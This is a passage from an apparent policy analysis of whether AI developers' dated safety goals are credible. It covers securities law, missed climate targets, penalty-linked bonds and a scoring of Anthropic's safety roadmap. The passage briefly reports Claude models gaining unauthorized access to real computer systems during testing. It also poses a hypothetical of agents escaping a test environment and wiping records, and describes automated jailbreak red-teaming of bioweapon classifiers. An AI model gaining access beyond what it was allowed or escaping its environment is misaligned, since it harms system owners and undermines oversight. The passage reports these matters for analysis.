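Developers that sell shares to the public also have to consider securities law. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that registers a company's shares and describes its business and risks. In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported that it had reached a threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

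That sentence had less legal protection than it would have had in an ordinary quarterly report, because the 1995 safe harbor excludes IPOs. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares registered by an S-1 can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that anyone lied or was careless.

Anthropic would still have some defenses, because it was partly reporting a belief about the future. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out wrong. But the statement can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, investors might have had a case if Anthropic had omitted internal measurements showing that progress was slowing. Courts can also dismiss a claim over a forecast if specific warnings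 accompanied it.

If progress slowed and the share price fell, investors might argue that Anthropic's statement had exaggerated how fast its research was speeding up. If a model caused a serious accident, they might argue that the statement had understated the danger. In both cases they could recover only what they lost on their shares, and the victims of the accident would have to sue under a different law.

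This legal exposure gives outsiders some reason to believe the statement. In the condition for keeping a pledge, L is higher for a false claim in an S-1 than for the same claim in a blog post. But the S-1 does not commit Anthropic to any particular response to reaching the threshold, so it makes the report more credible but does not add credibility to a promise.

Securities law also encourages companies to describe their risks vividly. Those descriptions help protect a company from suits by its shareholders, but they may help other plaintiffs sue it. Anthropic's amended S-1 warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Two days later, the four advocacy groups quoted this warning in their complaint.

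Now that Anthropic is a public company, its new forecasts to investors can qualify for the 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements. The safe harbor won't protect it against Bonta or the advocacy groups, because they are not suing under securities law.

### Why precise goals can be riskier

The table shows what would happen under each law if a developer made a sincere forecast about safety that turned out wrong.

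| Law | Who can sue | Is the developer protected? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ban on misleading statements | California's attorney general | Yes, if the forecast was also reasonable |
| SB 53, duty to follow the framework | California's attorney general | No, if the framework made the forecast result a requirement |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Not specifically; much depends on whether the forecast was likely to mislead people |
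| Securities law, statements in an S-1 | Investors who bought the registered shares | Partly, if it was an opinion and the company left out nothing important |
| Securities law, later statements by a public company | Investors | Usually, under the 1995 safe harbor |

Suppose two developers are each building a system that requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights. Developer A writes in its framework, "An outside auditor will confirm by December 31, 2027 that the system covers all our models." Developer B writes, "We take the security of our models seriously." Both finish the system in March 2028.

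The two companies are equally safe, but only A has missed anything. California's attorney general could seek a penalty against A for not complying with its framework. A customer who chose A for its security could claim to have been misled, and investors might sue if A's share price fell. A would probably have good defenses but would have to pay lawyers to present them, whereas nobody could easily sue B.

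The cost may be modest for any one goal. Say A expects a 30% chance of missing its date and a 10% chance that a miss leads to a legal dispute, which would cost $20 million. Its expected legal cost is then 0.3 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $600,000. With twenty such goals it would be $12 million, and a general counsel who saw no clear benefit from publishing them might advise against it. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often missed safety goals lead to lawsuits.)

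SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a description of its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers, among other things. The description does not have to include dates or numbers, so legal risk affects how precise a developer will be more than whether it publishes anything.

Vague statements also carry some legal risk, because Bonta's suit attacks fairly general assurances about control and oversight. But he needed an investigation to find evidence against them, and he alleges that OpenAI obstructed it. Anyone who read the auditor's report could show that A had missed its date. Because a miss is easy to prove, outsiders can believe an indicator, but a miss is also easier to sue over.

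A can reduce its risk by separating its forecast from its promise, as the Australian case suggested. It would forecast the date but promise only that it will not release new models until the auditor has confirmed the system.

### Proposals for safe harbors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. It recommends safe harbors for auditors and safety researchers, but not for the developers they examine. Without this protection, an auditor might turn down the riskiest work for fear that a company would sue over an honest but damaging report. The safe harbors would cover those who follow good auditing practice and disclose flaws responsibly. They would also stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts for legitimate tests. Developers could promise much of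 this in contracts without waiting for a new law.

An outside resolver would need similar protection. If it ruled that a developer had missed an indicator and the developer's share price fell, the developer might sue, and a resolver that was a small nonprofit could not afford to defend itself for two years. A resolver that feared a lawsuit might decide every doubtful case in the developer's favor.

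Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about giving legal protection to the developers themselves. They think the case for it is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented. They believe that giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

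Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. In return, developers would have to publish documents on how their models work and where they fail. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defense if someone sued them over an injury.

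The main objection to such laws is that they would excuse negligence. Suppose a certified developer skips a routine check of its test environment, and its agents escape and wipe another company's records. If certification blocks the lawsuit, the other company bears the loss and the developer has less reason to make the check next time. Supporters can reply that developers would have to meet a standard to be certified, but this answers the objection only if the standard covers the checks that matter and the certifier notices when a developer stops making them.

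A safe harbor for forward indicators could avoid most of this problem by protecting the forecast but not the conduct. If the developer had predicted that it would secure its test environment by June and was late, nobody could sue it merely because the prediction was wrong, but the company that lost its records could still sue over the skipped check. To qualify, a forward indicator would need fixed wording and an outside resolver.

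Legislators would still have to decide how to treat careless forecasts. SB 53 leaves a developer open to liability for a sincere but unreasonable forecast, while the United Kingdom's new prospectus rules protect it unless it was reckless or dishonest. More developers would probably publish dates under the British standard, but some would do so without checking the dates with their engineers. A public record of hits and misses would reveal which developers did this often, though that might take years.

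Legislators could also require every large developer to publish a few dated indicators, so that B could no longer avoid legal risk by giving no dates. A federal duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft, would make both companies answer for how they protected their models, whatever they had or hadn't predicted.

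## What happens when companies miss measurable public targets?

Investors react to a missed earnings forecast because their own money depends on the company's profits. Few people have such a direct interest in whether a company meets a voluntary safety or environmental target, even one with a number and a date. The climate targets that more than a thousand companies set for 2020 show what can happen without that interest.

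### How 320 targets disappeared

In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from its 2013 level. When 2020 came, Finnair didn't mention the target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

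*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) looked for the results of 1,041 companies' emissions targets for 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

| Result | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported that it met its target | 633 | 61% |
| The company reported that it missed | 88 | 8% |
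| The researchers could find no reported result | 320 | 31% |

Only 12% of the companies that reported a result had missed. The silent companies probably did much worse. For 117 of them, the researchers could compare the target with the company's emissions, and Columbia News Service reports that 63% would have missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 28% of the whole sample missed, instead of the 8% that admitted it. (This is a rough estimate, because the 117 all had targets for total emissions and the others may differ.)

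Hardly anyone noticed the misses. Lu and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 companies that had missed, and all three had already acknowledged the miss in their own sustainability reports. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. Share prices, trading volumes and environmental ratings didn't change significantly. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage and drew a favorable response from rating agencies, so companies could benefit from announcing a target with little penalty for missing it.

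A sample of 88 is too small to rule out a modest effect on share prices, and some investors may have foreseen the misses from earlier emissions data. Neither limitation affects the count of 320 targets that disappeared. Almost a third of the companies never reported a result, even though their targets had numbers and deadlines, which many AI safety pledges lack.

Outsiders do not always check the targets they could check, and a company can fail a check without losing anything. Outsiders could have checked Finnair's target. A nonprofit did check whether xAI met the deadline for its safety policy, and reporters covered the miss, but xAI faced no penalty. Checking raises p in the condition g ≤ p × L, but the company must also lose something by missing its target.

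### Outside checks in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began in the United States in 1988, after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members of the industry's trade association promised to reduce pollution and prevent accidents. At first, members assessed themselves, and chief executives signed annual reports on their company's progress. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

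Few outsiders trusted the program, and Quality Digest describes growing calls for independent oversight. From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used data from 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

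Certification may still have helped at some plants or had an effect too small to detect. One possible explanation for these results is that the auditors were checking something other than pollution. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, they confirm that a company has implemented the program's requirements, which a company can do without polluting less.

Having outsiders check the outcome doesn't always make a company meet its target either. According to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), about seven in ten S&P 500 companies had outsiders review their figures for direct emissions and purchased electricity in 2024. Yet 58% of the S&P 500 companies with targets for direct emissions reported that those emissions had stayed flat or risen between 2021 and 2025. Some may still meet their targets. But the reviewers only establish that the figures are sound,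 and sound figures can show that a company is failing.

### Bonds with a penalty for missing

A sustainability-linked bond adds a financial cost for missing a target. A company that sells a bond borrows money from investors and pays them interest, called the coupon, until it repays the loan on a fixed date. With a sustainability-linked bond, the company can spend the money on anything, but it also names a measurable target and a date, and an outside verifier usually checks the result. If the company misses the target, it typically has to pay a higher coupon, with the increase called the step-up, for the rest of the bond's life.

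Sustainability-linked bonds have all the parts of a forward indicator, plus a penalty for missing the target. Enel, an Italian energy company, sold the first one in 2019 and later had to pay what was then the largest penalty in that market.

In 2021 and 2022, Enel sold ten bonds linked to a single target, which was to limit its greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of electricity it generated. Enel (2024) reported emissions of 160 grams per kilowatt-hour, after the accounting firm KPMG had reviewed the figure. The interest rate on each bond then rose by 0.25 percentage points.

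One of the ten was a €1.25 billion bond due in June 2030. The step-up costs Enel an extra €3.125 million a year (0.25% of €1.25 billion), or €18.75 million over the six annual payments from 2025 to 2030. For all ten bonds, worth about $11 billion, the total is roughly €83 million, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

Enel had a good excuse. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce, the Italian government had power companies burn as much coal as possible until September 2023, and Spain delayed the closure of one of Enel's coal plants. Enel says it would otherwise have been well below 148 grams. It still had to pay, because the contracts required payment if it missed the target for any reason.

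Unlike Finnair, Enel published its miss and the reasons for it next to a list of the affected bonds. Such reporting seems common among companies that sell these bonds. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit, found that 48 of the 50 companies it sampled publicly reported their progress against their targets, though often with poor explanations. The contrast with the 320 missing results suggests that a contract with investors makes it much harder to drop a target quietly, although companies willing to sell such bonds may have been more open to begin with.

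After Enel confirmed the miss, the affected bonds gained 0.59% on average compared with its other bonds, the pensions magazine IPE reported. They rose because they now paid more interest. Some analysts welcomed the miss as proof that the target had been ambitious. A manager at a Danish pension fund agreed that misses were good for the market overall, but worried that companies might stop trying if their targets proved unrealistic.

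### Are the penalties large enough?

The €83 million was a small sum for Enel. The research firm CreditSights had estimated a higher cost, €107 million, and still concluded that it would "barely move the dial", according to Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. The miss also raised the interest rate on Enel's €13.5 billion credit line, but by only 0.05 percentage points (BNN Bloomberg (2024)).

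*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) shows that a sustainability-linked bond gives a company reason to work toward its target only if the penalty for missing it is large enough relative to the cost of meeting it. The paper also finds some evidence that the bonds work. After selling one, companies reduced their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that hadn't. But a company that already plans to close its coal plants has good reason to choose this kind of bond, so the bonds may deserve only part of the credit.

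Some companies can miss the target and still save money overall, because investors accept lower interest on sustainability-linked bonds from the start. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) cites an estimate that companies saved an average of 0.292 percentage points a year, while the average step-up, the increase in interest after a missed target, was 0.266 points. At those rates, a company that sells a €1 billion ten-year bond and misses a target at the end of year six would save €29.2 million over the ten years and pay a penalty of €10.6 million over the last four. A later version of the estimate put the saving at 0.215 points, which would still leave the company almost €11 million better off.

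Berrada and colleagues object that such comparisons make investors look too generous, since investors are paying partly for the chance of receiving the penalty. In their own test, which allows for this, 36% of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the company had been certain to miss its target and pay the penalty.

Ul Haq and Doumbia examined 208 bonds and found that about 60% of those with only step-up penalties had a total step-up of exactly 0.25 points, with no clear reason for the figure. They also looked at two ways of shrinking the penalty:

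- **Late target dates.** A company pays the step-up only after the target date, so a later date means fewer payments. A step-up that was 0.25 points larger went with a target date about 11% of the bond's life later, or roughly a year on a ten-year bond.
- **Early repayment.** Forty of the bonds let the company repay investors early in a way that could reduce or avoid the penalty. Among those with step-ups, fewer than half charged the company extra for doing this with its target unmet, and the average charge was only 0.154% of the loan, paid once.

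The bonds were too new for the study to show whether companies would repay early to avoid a penalty. Companies with high emissions were more likely to set late dates, which suggests they were at least preparing for a missed target.

Some contracts go further and let the company change its targets after selling the bond, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. Companies can also choose weak targets. Another Climate Bonds Initiative study, described in InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*, found that more than 80% of 768 bonds were out of line with global climate goals. Not all targets are easy, though. Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* reports that four of the 17 bonds a research institute analyzed in 2024 had missed their targets.

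Investors haven't pushed hard for larger penalties. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, by Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, studied bonds issued between 2019 and 2025. Companies borrowed more cheaply if the contract contained a step-up clause, which raises the interest rate if the company misses its target, but the size of the increase made no consistent difference. The bonds' prices also changed little when a company reported that it was off track. If lenders to AI developers behaved the same way, a developer could get most of the benefit of looking committed by agreeing to a token penalty.

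Companies can also stop selling the bonds. In the first quarter of 2026, European sales were €0.52 billion, almost 90% less than a year earlier, according to AFME's *ESG Finance Report* (2026). Accusations of greenwashing had already put many investors off.

### Could a missed AI safety indicator cost money?

An AI developer could write a safety indicator into a bond or loan in the same way. For example, the interest rate could rise if an outside auditor has not confirmed by December 31, 2027 that two employees must approve any copying of model weights.

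Suppose the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and $10 billion of debt with five years left to run. An interest rate step-up of 0.25 percentage points would cost it $25 million a year, or about eleven hours of revenue, and $125 million over the five years.

That penalty could still be enough to enforce some promises. If the approval system costs $10 million to build, the developer saves money by building it on time. But suppose the developer promises to hold back a new model until outside testers have finished, and breaking that promise would earn it an extra $480 million in profit. If the resolver has an 80% chance of detecting the breach, the expected penalty is only $100 million, so the developer releases the model. The penalty would have to be at least $600 million to change that decision, or a step-up of 1.2 percentage points, almost five times the usual one.

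A developer should therefore set the penalty for each promise according to what it would gain by breaking it. Outsiders should be suspicious if every penalty is 0.25 points. A developer with little debt could put up a deposit instead. For the most valuable models, the gain from breaking a promise may be larger than any penalty a developer would agree to.

Lenders are the simplest choice to receive the money because they already have a contract with the developer, and the prospect of extra interest gives them a reason to watch the result. However, they would profit from a safety failure whose risks fall mostly on other people. Customers who relied on the promise have a better claim to it, and a developer could pay them through a discount.

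A fund for safety research would spread the benefit more widely. A few sustainability-linked bonds require a donation after a miss, but the company chooses the recipient. An AI developer with that choice could count money it was going to give anyway, so an independent party should choose the fund. The resolver should receive none of the money, because it would then gain by ruling against the developer.

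Penalties work better for commitments about a developer's own actions than for forecasts. If a developer had to pay whenever an honest forecast turned out wrong, it would have reason to publish later dates or none at all. Enel's case also shows that a company may have to pay for events largely outside its control.

The contract should also prevent the developer from avoiding the penalty by repaying its loan early. Some sustainability-linked bonds do this by replacing the step-up with a lump sum due when the company repays the bond. In every such bond that Ul Haq and Doumbia examined, a company that repaid early without having met its target still owed the full lump sum.

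## What have Anthropic's dated safety goals shown so far?

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing so far to a live trial of forward indicators for AI safety. Since February 2026, the company has set itself twelve goals with target dates, often said how confident it was, and publicly reported the results. It has closed seven. But Anthropic writes the goals, decides when to change them and grades itself, and it pays no financial penalty for missing one.

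### What Anthropic owes on a goal

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the commitment to pause. In the current policy, it describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress on them openly. The company can change a goal, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Mowshowitz guessed that the goals have their own document "because they get updated a lot."

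Anthropic hopes the goals will act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they might otherwise put off. For example, a new security control might need help from three departments that each have a product to ship first. All three can leave it until next quarter if nobody outside knows about it, but if the company has published a date, a manager who wants a delay has to justify missing a public deadline.

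Dated goals can push a company to act even if no outsider judges whether it met them. All of Anthropic's full-time employees and its board get the unredacted roadmap, so many of them can see whether the company did the work. The public gets a redacted version and Anthropic's own assessments of whether it met its goals.

### The seven closed goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording of every goal the company has finished, changed or retired. The table combines this archive with the roadmap's change log. Dates without a year are in 2026.

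| Goal | Date set | Stated confidence | Original date | Later changes | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects ("moonshots") | February 19 | High | April 1 | None | Completed "by April 2nd" |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February 19 | High | April 1 | None | Completed March 29 |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | February 19 | None stated | July 1 | None | Completed, as logged on July 8 |
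| Secure research prototype, Phase 1: list the parts needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines | April 2 | None stated | May 15 | Moved on May 5 to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | April 2 | None stated | September 30 | Renamed "inference verification" | Broadly achieved "in full" |
| Check that Claude's training and behavior match its constitution | February 19 | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1 | One deadline reworded on July 10 | None; retired October 19 |
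| Automate red-teaming so that it finds jailbreaks at least as well as outsiders do | February 19 | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6 |

The archive puts the three security research goals under one heading. The table separates them because each called for a different result.

The data-retention report was about customers whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping what they send to Claude. These contracts protect privacy but make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report three days early. It had also given itself six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5, within that limit, it announced that it wouldn't set one. It was already working on a major project in this area, and it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure without a public date.

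The work seems to have continued. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on September 1, described a system that checks for misuse while keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. If this was the project Anthropic had in mind, it made progress without a dated goal, but outsiders couldn't tell whether September was early or late.

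Ten days before the secure research prototype was due, Anthropic moved the deadline. It wanted the people involved to work first on more basic security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. That may well have been the right decision, but whether a change breaks Anthropic's rule against weakening goals that it can't achieve depends on the reason for the change, which only Anthropic can check.

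In October the company reported that it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need. It had not focused on comparable physical security, such as guards for the rooms that hold the machines. The project included physical security, but Phase 1 required only the list and a first estimate of costs and timelines. On a literal reading, leaving out physical security did not breach the Phase 1 goal, and the working prototypes went beyond what it required. The project also seems to have changed Anthropic's view of isolated networks. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

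A small mistake in Anthropic's roadmap shows why a resolver needs fixed wording. For almost three months, the roadmap gave the Phase 1 deadline as September 15 instead of September 30. Anthropic corrected the date in July and logged the correction. If it had left the error and finished on September 20, a resolver would have had to decide which date counted.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

The alignment goal covered several kinds of work. It was meant to ensure that Claude's training and behavior matched its constitution, a public document that describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from the model. The goal was due on October 1. On October 19 Anthropic retired it "in its current form" without saying whether it had met it. The company's account of the parts was mixed:

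- It kept the public constitution up to date.
- It assessed how well its models followed the constitution. It also used interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, in the assessments it published with recent models.
- It tested its safety arguments on models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave, though "not as extensively as we had intended".
- It checked a sample of training data against the constitution, but stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also found nothing.

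Anthropic probably missed this goal as originally worded. It had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments, and it acknowledged in the February text that its exercises up to then were too limited to count as thorough. Its decision to stop the data check is easier to defend, although a check for rare problems can be worth running even if it finds nothing for months.

The confidence ratings did not predict which part would fall short. Anthropic expressed only moderate confidence in the interpretability work, which it says went well. It expressed high confidence in the other parts of the alignment assessments, which seem to include the red-teaming that fell short.

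The timing is harder to excuse. A developer that changes a goal before the due date may have learned that the goal was poor. After that date, it can still drop the goal, but it should first say whether it met it. A resolver would have had to answer that question whatever the company thought of the goal by then.

Anthropic had also changed one part of this goal in July, in what it called a clarification. The original promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The new wording started the 90 days when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the updated text. Suppose the company revised the constitution on March 1 and deployed a model trained on it on June 1. The old wording would have required publication by May 30, and the new wording by August 30. The new rule is clearer, but in this example it would give the company three more months. Readers can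 compare the two versions because Anthropic described both in its log.

Anthropic's policy requires its regular Risk Reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came too early to cover the retirement. The next report is due by February 2027 and should show whether Anthropic considers the alignment goal missed.

Outsiders have reviewed some of the related evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not confirm that the company had done the work.

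### Twenty-four comparisons

The red-teaming goal has the most precise published result. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks that get past the classifiers. The goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined.

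Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026. The comparison paired each of eight questions that participants had tried to get answered with each of three generations of classifiers. For each of the 24 combinations, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

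This result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because a question that suits the system will probably suit it against all three classifiers. But the system did better overall on all eight questions. If it had been evenly matched with the best humans, and the questions were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

The published test differs from the one Anthropic described in February.

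| | Goal set in February | Result published in October |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | Chemical and biological | Biological |
| Human standard | The "collective abilities" of all bounty participants | The best human submission in each comparison |
| Basis for the verdict | A report on whether the internal findings are "more substantial in aggregate" | The 24 comparisons and Anthropic's judgment that the findings are more substantial |

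The most obvious gap is the lack of chemical weapons. A system good at breaking the biological classifiers will probably be good at breaking chemical ones too, but the 24 comparisons don't show this.

The change in the human standard matters less than it may seem, because the best of many submissions already reflects what the whole crowd can do. But a crowd can also find a wider range of jailbreaks. Suppose participants found ten different jailbreaks for a question, and the system found one that worked better than any of them. The system would win the comparison, but if Anthropic then fixed only the system's jailbreak, the other ten might still work. The words "in aggregate" should cover the range of jailbreaks found, but Anthropic's October update does not give the number on either side. It also doesn't explain what made one result better than another, or whether the system had information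 about the classifiers that the participants lacked. Anthropic said it planned to publish a longer account.

The result is still much more informative than "we improved our red-teaming" would have been. Critics have something definite to question, and another team could repeat the comparison if it had the classifiers, the questions and the human submissions.

Anthropic finished almost three months early. In February it had said this was a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict, so it may have set too easy a goal, or AI may have improved at the task faster than Anthropic expected, and we can't tell which from one result.

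The goal also measured only one way the safeguards could fail. A strong red-teaming system can find weaknesses in a classifier, but it won't help when the classifier isn't running, as in the conversations described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### How many results can outsiders confirm?

Anthropic reports that it completed six of the seven closed goals. An outsider could independently confirm one of the six, the publication of policy proposals. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), dated June, sets out what governments should require of developers in the near term and how they should prepare for biological and cyber attacks. The goal also required the proposals to be "ambitious" and to manage AI risks "globally", but whether they meet those requirements is a matter of opinion.

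Outsiders can confirm only part of the result for two other goals. They can't read the data-retention report, but they could see that Anthropic announced its decision within six weeks. A post listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes progress on proving which model produced an output, but outsiders can't see the prototype running on Anthropic's systems. For the secure research prototype and the red-teaming result, they have only the company's account. Anthropic also published the two projects it chose for the first moonshot goal, but outsiders have only its account of whether work on them had begun.

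The only result of Anthropic's dated safety goals that outsiders can confirm is the publication of a document. Goals to publish something are easy to check, but outsiders learn little from them about whether a developer's models have become safer. The chemical industry's audits had a similar weakness.

### Changing the scoring rule

Even if Anthropic's account of the facts is accurate, its score depends on the rule for counting.

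| Rule | Met | Missed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original date and wording | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest date and wording | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's own verdict | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Only what outsiders can confirm | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The secure research prototype missed its original date in May but met the revised one in September. The alignment goal counts as a miss under the first two rules but has no result under the third, because Anthropic retired it without a verdict. Anthropic's success rate is therefore 71% under the first rule, 86% under the second, and 100% under the third, which counts only goals that received a verdict.

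The first row counts two goals as met despite some doubt. The red-teaming test left out chemical weapons, and the first moonshot goal was due on April 1 but the archive describes it only as complete "by April 2nd". A very strict judge might find that Anthropic had met three of the seven goals. Whether the moonshot goal was a day late hardly matters for safety, but it would matter to a resolver, and a completion date in the log would have settled it.

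None of these scores is a good estimate of Anthropic's reliability, because seven results are too few and the goals differ greatly in difficulty. No one can check whether the company's confidence was well calibrated either, because "moderate confidence" could mean 55% or 80%, and results from a hundred goals would not fix this.

### The five open goals

Anthropic's roadmap still listed five goals as open in late November.

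| Goal | Date set | Target date | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | October 19, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators |
| Automated attack investigations | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with "minimal or no human involvement" |
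| "Eyes on everything" | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company, and use AI to search them for problems |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October 19, 2026 | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why it decided not to |
| "Leveling up across the board" | February 2026 | July 1, 2027 | Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

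Anthropic's first goal to fall due is to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by December 16. This is one of the easiest goals to check, because anyone can see whether Anthropic has published it.

The goal on the pace of AI development is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it didn't. Anthropic may already have met it. On November 30 Amodei published an essay with proposed principles for AI legislation, and Johnson reported that Amodei had urged the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training. It is unclear from the goal's wording whether an essay by the chief executive counts.

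The "Eyes on everything" goal matters more for safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing, because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. Close monitoring could help catch such behavior sooner. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's records are "comprehensive", as the goal puts it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports more definite figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and describes plans for independent evaluators to monitor such figures. A threshold for one of them would have made the goal easier to settle.

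The "leveling up" goal has a different weakness, which is that its list of improvements can change. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms. The additions make the goal more ambitious, but they also make it harder to tell whether Anthropic has met it. If the list grew from 20 improvements to 24 and the company made 15 of the original 20, it would have made 75% of the old list but only 62.5% of the new one, and either might count as a strong majority.

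The goals' fixed dates may also be too late if the danger arrives early. In the roadmap, Anthropic forecasts that it will have accomplished most of its goals by the time AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. When Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, it had not finished "eyes on everything" or the automated attack investigations, and it had retired the alignment goal. The forecast hasn't clearly failed, because Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models.

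### Is a public log enough?

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that outsiders can reconstruct what happened. A reader can look up both the old goal and the new one and apply a stricter scoring rule than the company did, which isn't possible for many of the 2020 climate targets. Anthropic also admitted shortfalls that outsiders could not have discovered, such as the limited red-teaming of its alignment arguments. Williams and Freund argue that concrete near-term goals make it easier to assess how realistic the company's plans are.

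They also warn that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". It can choose easy goals, move a date when it falls behind, and describe a partial result as broadly achieved. Mowshowitz found some good details in the roadmap but thought most of it was very high-level. Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its verdicts were right.

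A complete log also doesn't stop a company from setting fewer goals. The roadmap began with eight goals and now has five, two of which are promises to publish something about policy. Anthropic said it would set new goals when it achieved old ones, but it did not replace the red-teaming goal with a harder one. It has had no dated alignment goal since October. It says it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective, which is reasonable, but it has not given a date by which it will finish.

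Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. An auditor could check this against payroll and accounts, even if the research had to stay secret. The audit would show that Anthropic was putting effort into the goals, but not that the research was working.

No other frontier developer appears to publish a comparable list of dated safety goals with a log of its results. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge and xAI's promise to revise its policy had deadlines, but each was a single promise, and developers don't have to publish the forecasts that the European Union's code requires. Anthropic hopes that others will publish roadmaps too. Until one does, outsiders can't tell whether meeting five goals out of seven is good for a company in Anthropic's position, because they have no similar record to compare it with.

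## How should an indicator be written so that outsiders can settle it?

Anthropic's goals are hard to score partly because two fair judges could disagree about what "comprehensive" or "strong majority" means. A date and a number don't always prevent such disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive made a forecast in 2025 that had both, and people still argued about whether it came true.

### AI writing 90% of the code

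On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The six months ended on September 10, 2025. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant or what counted as code, and whether his prediction came true depends on both.

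| Which code | AI's estimated share in fall 2025 | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in production, all companies | 20% to 25% | No |
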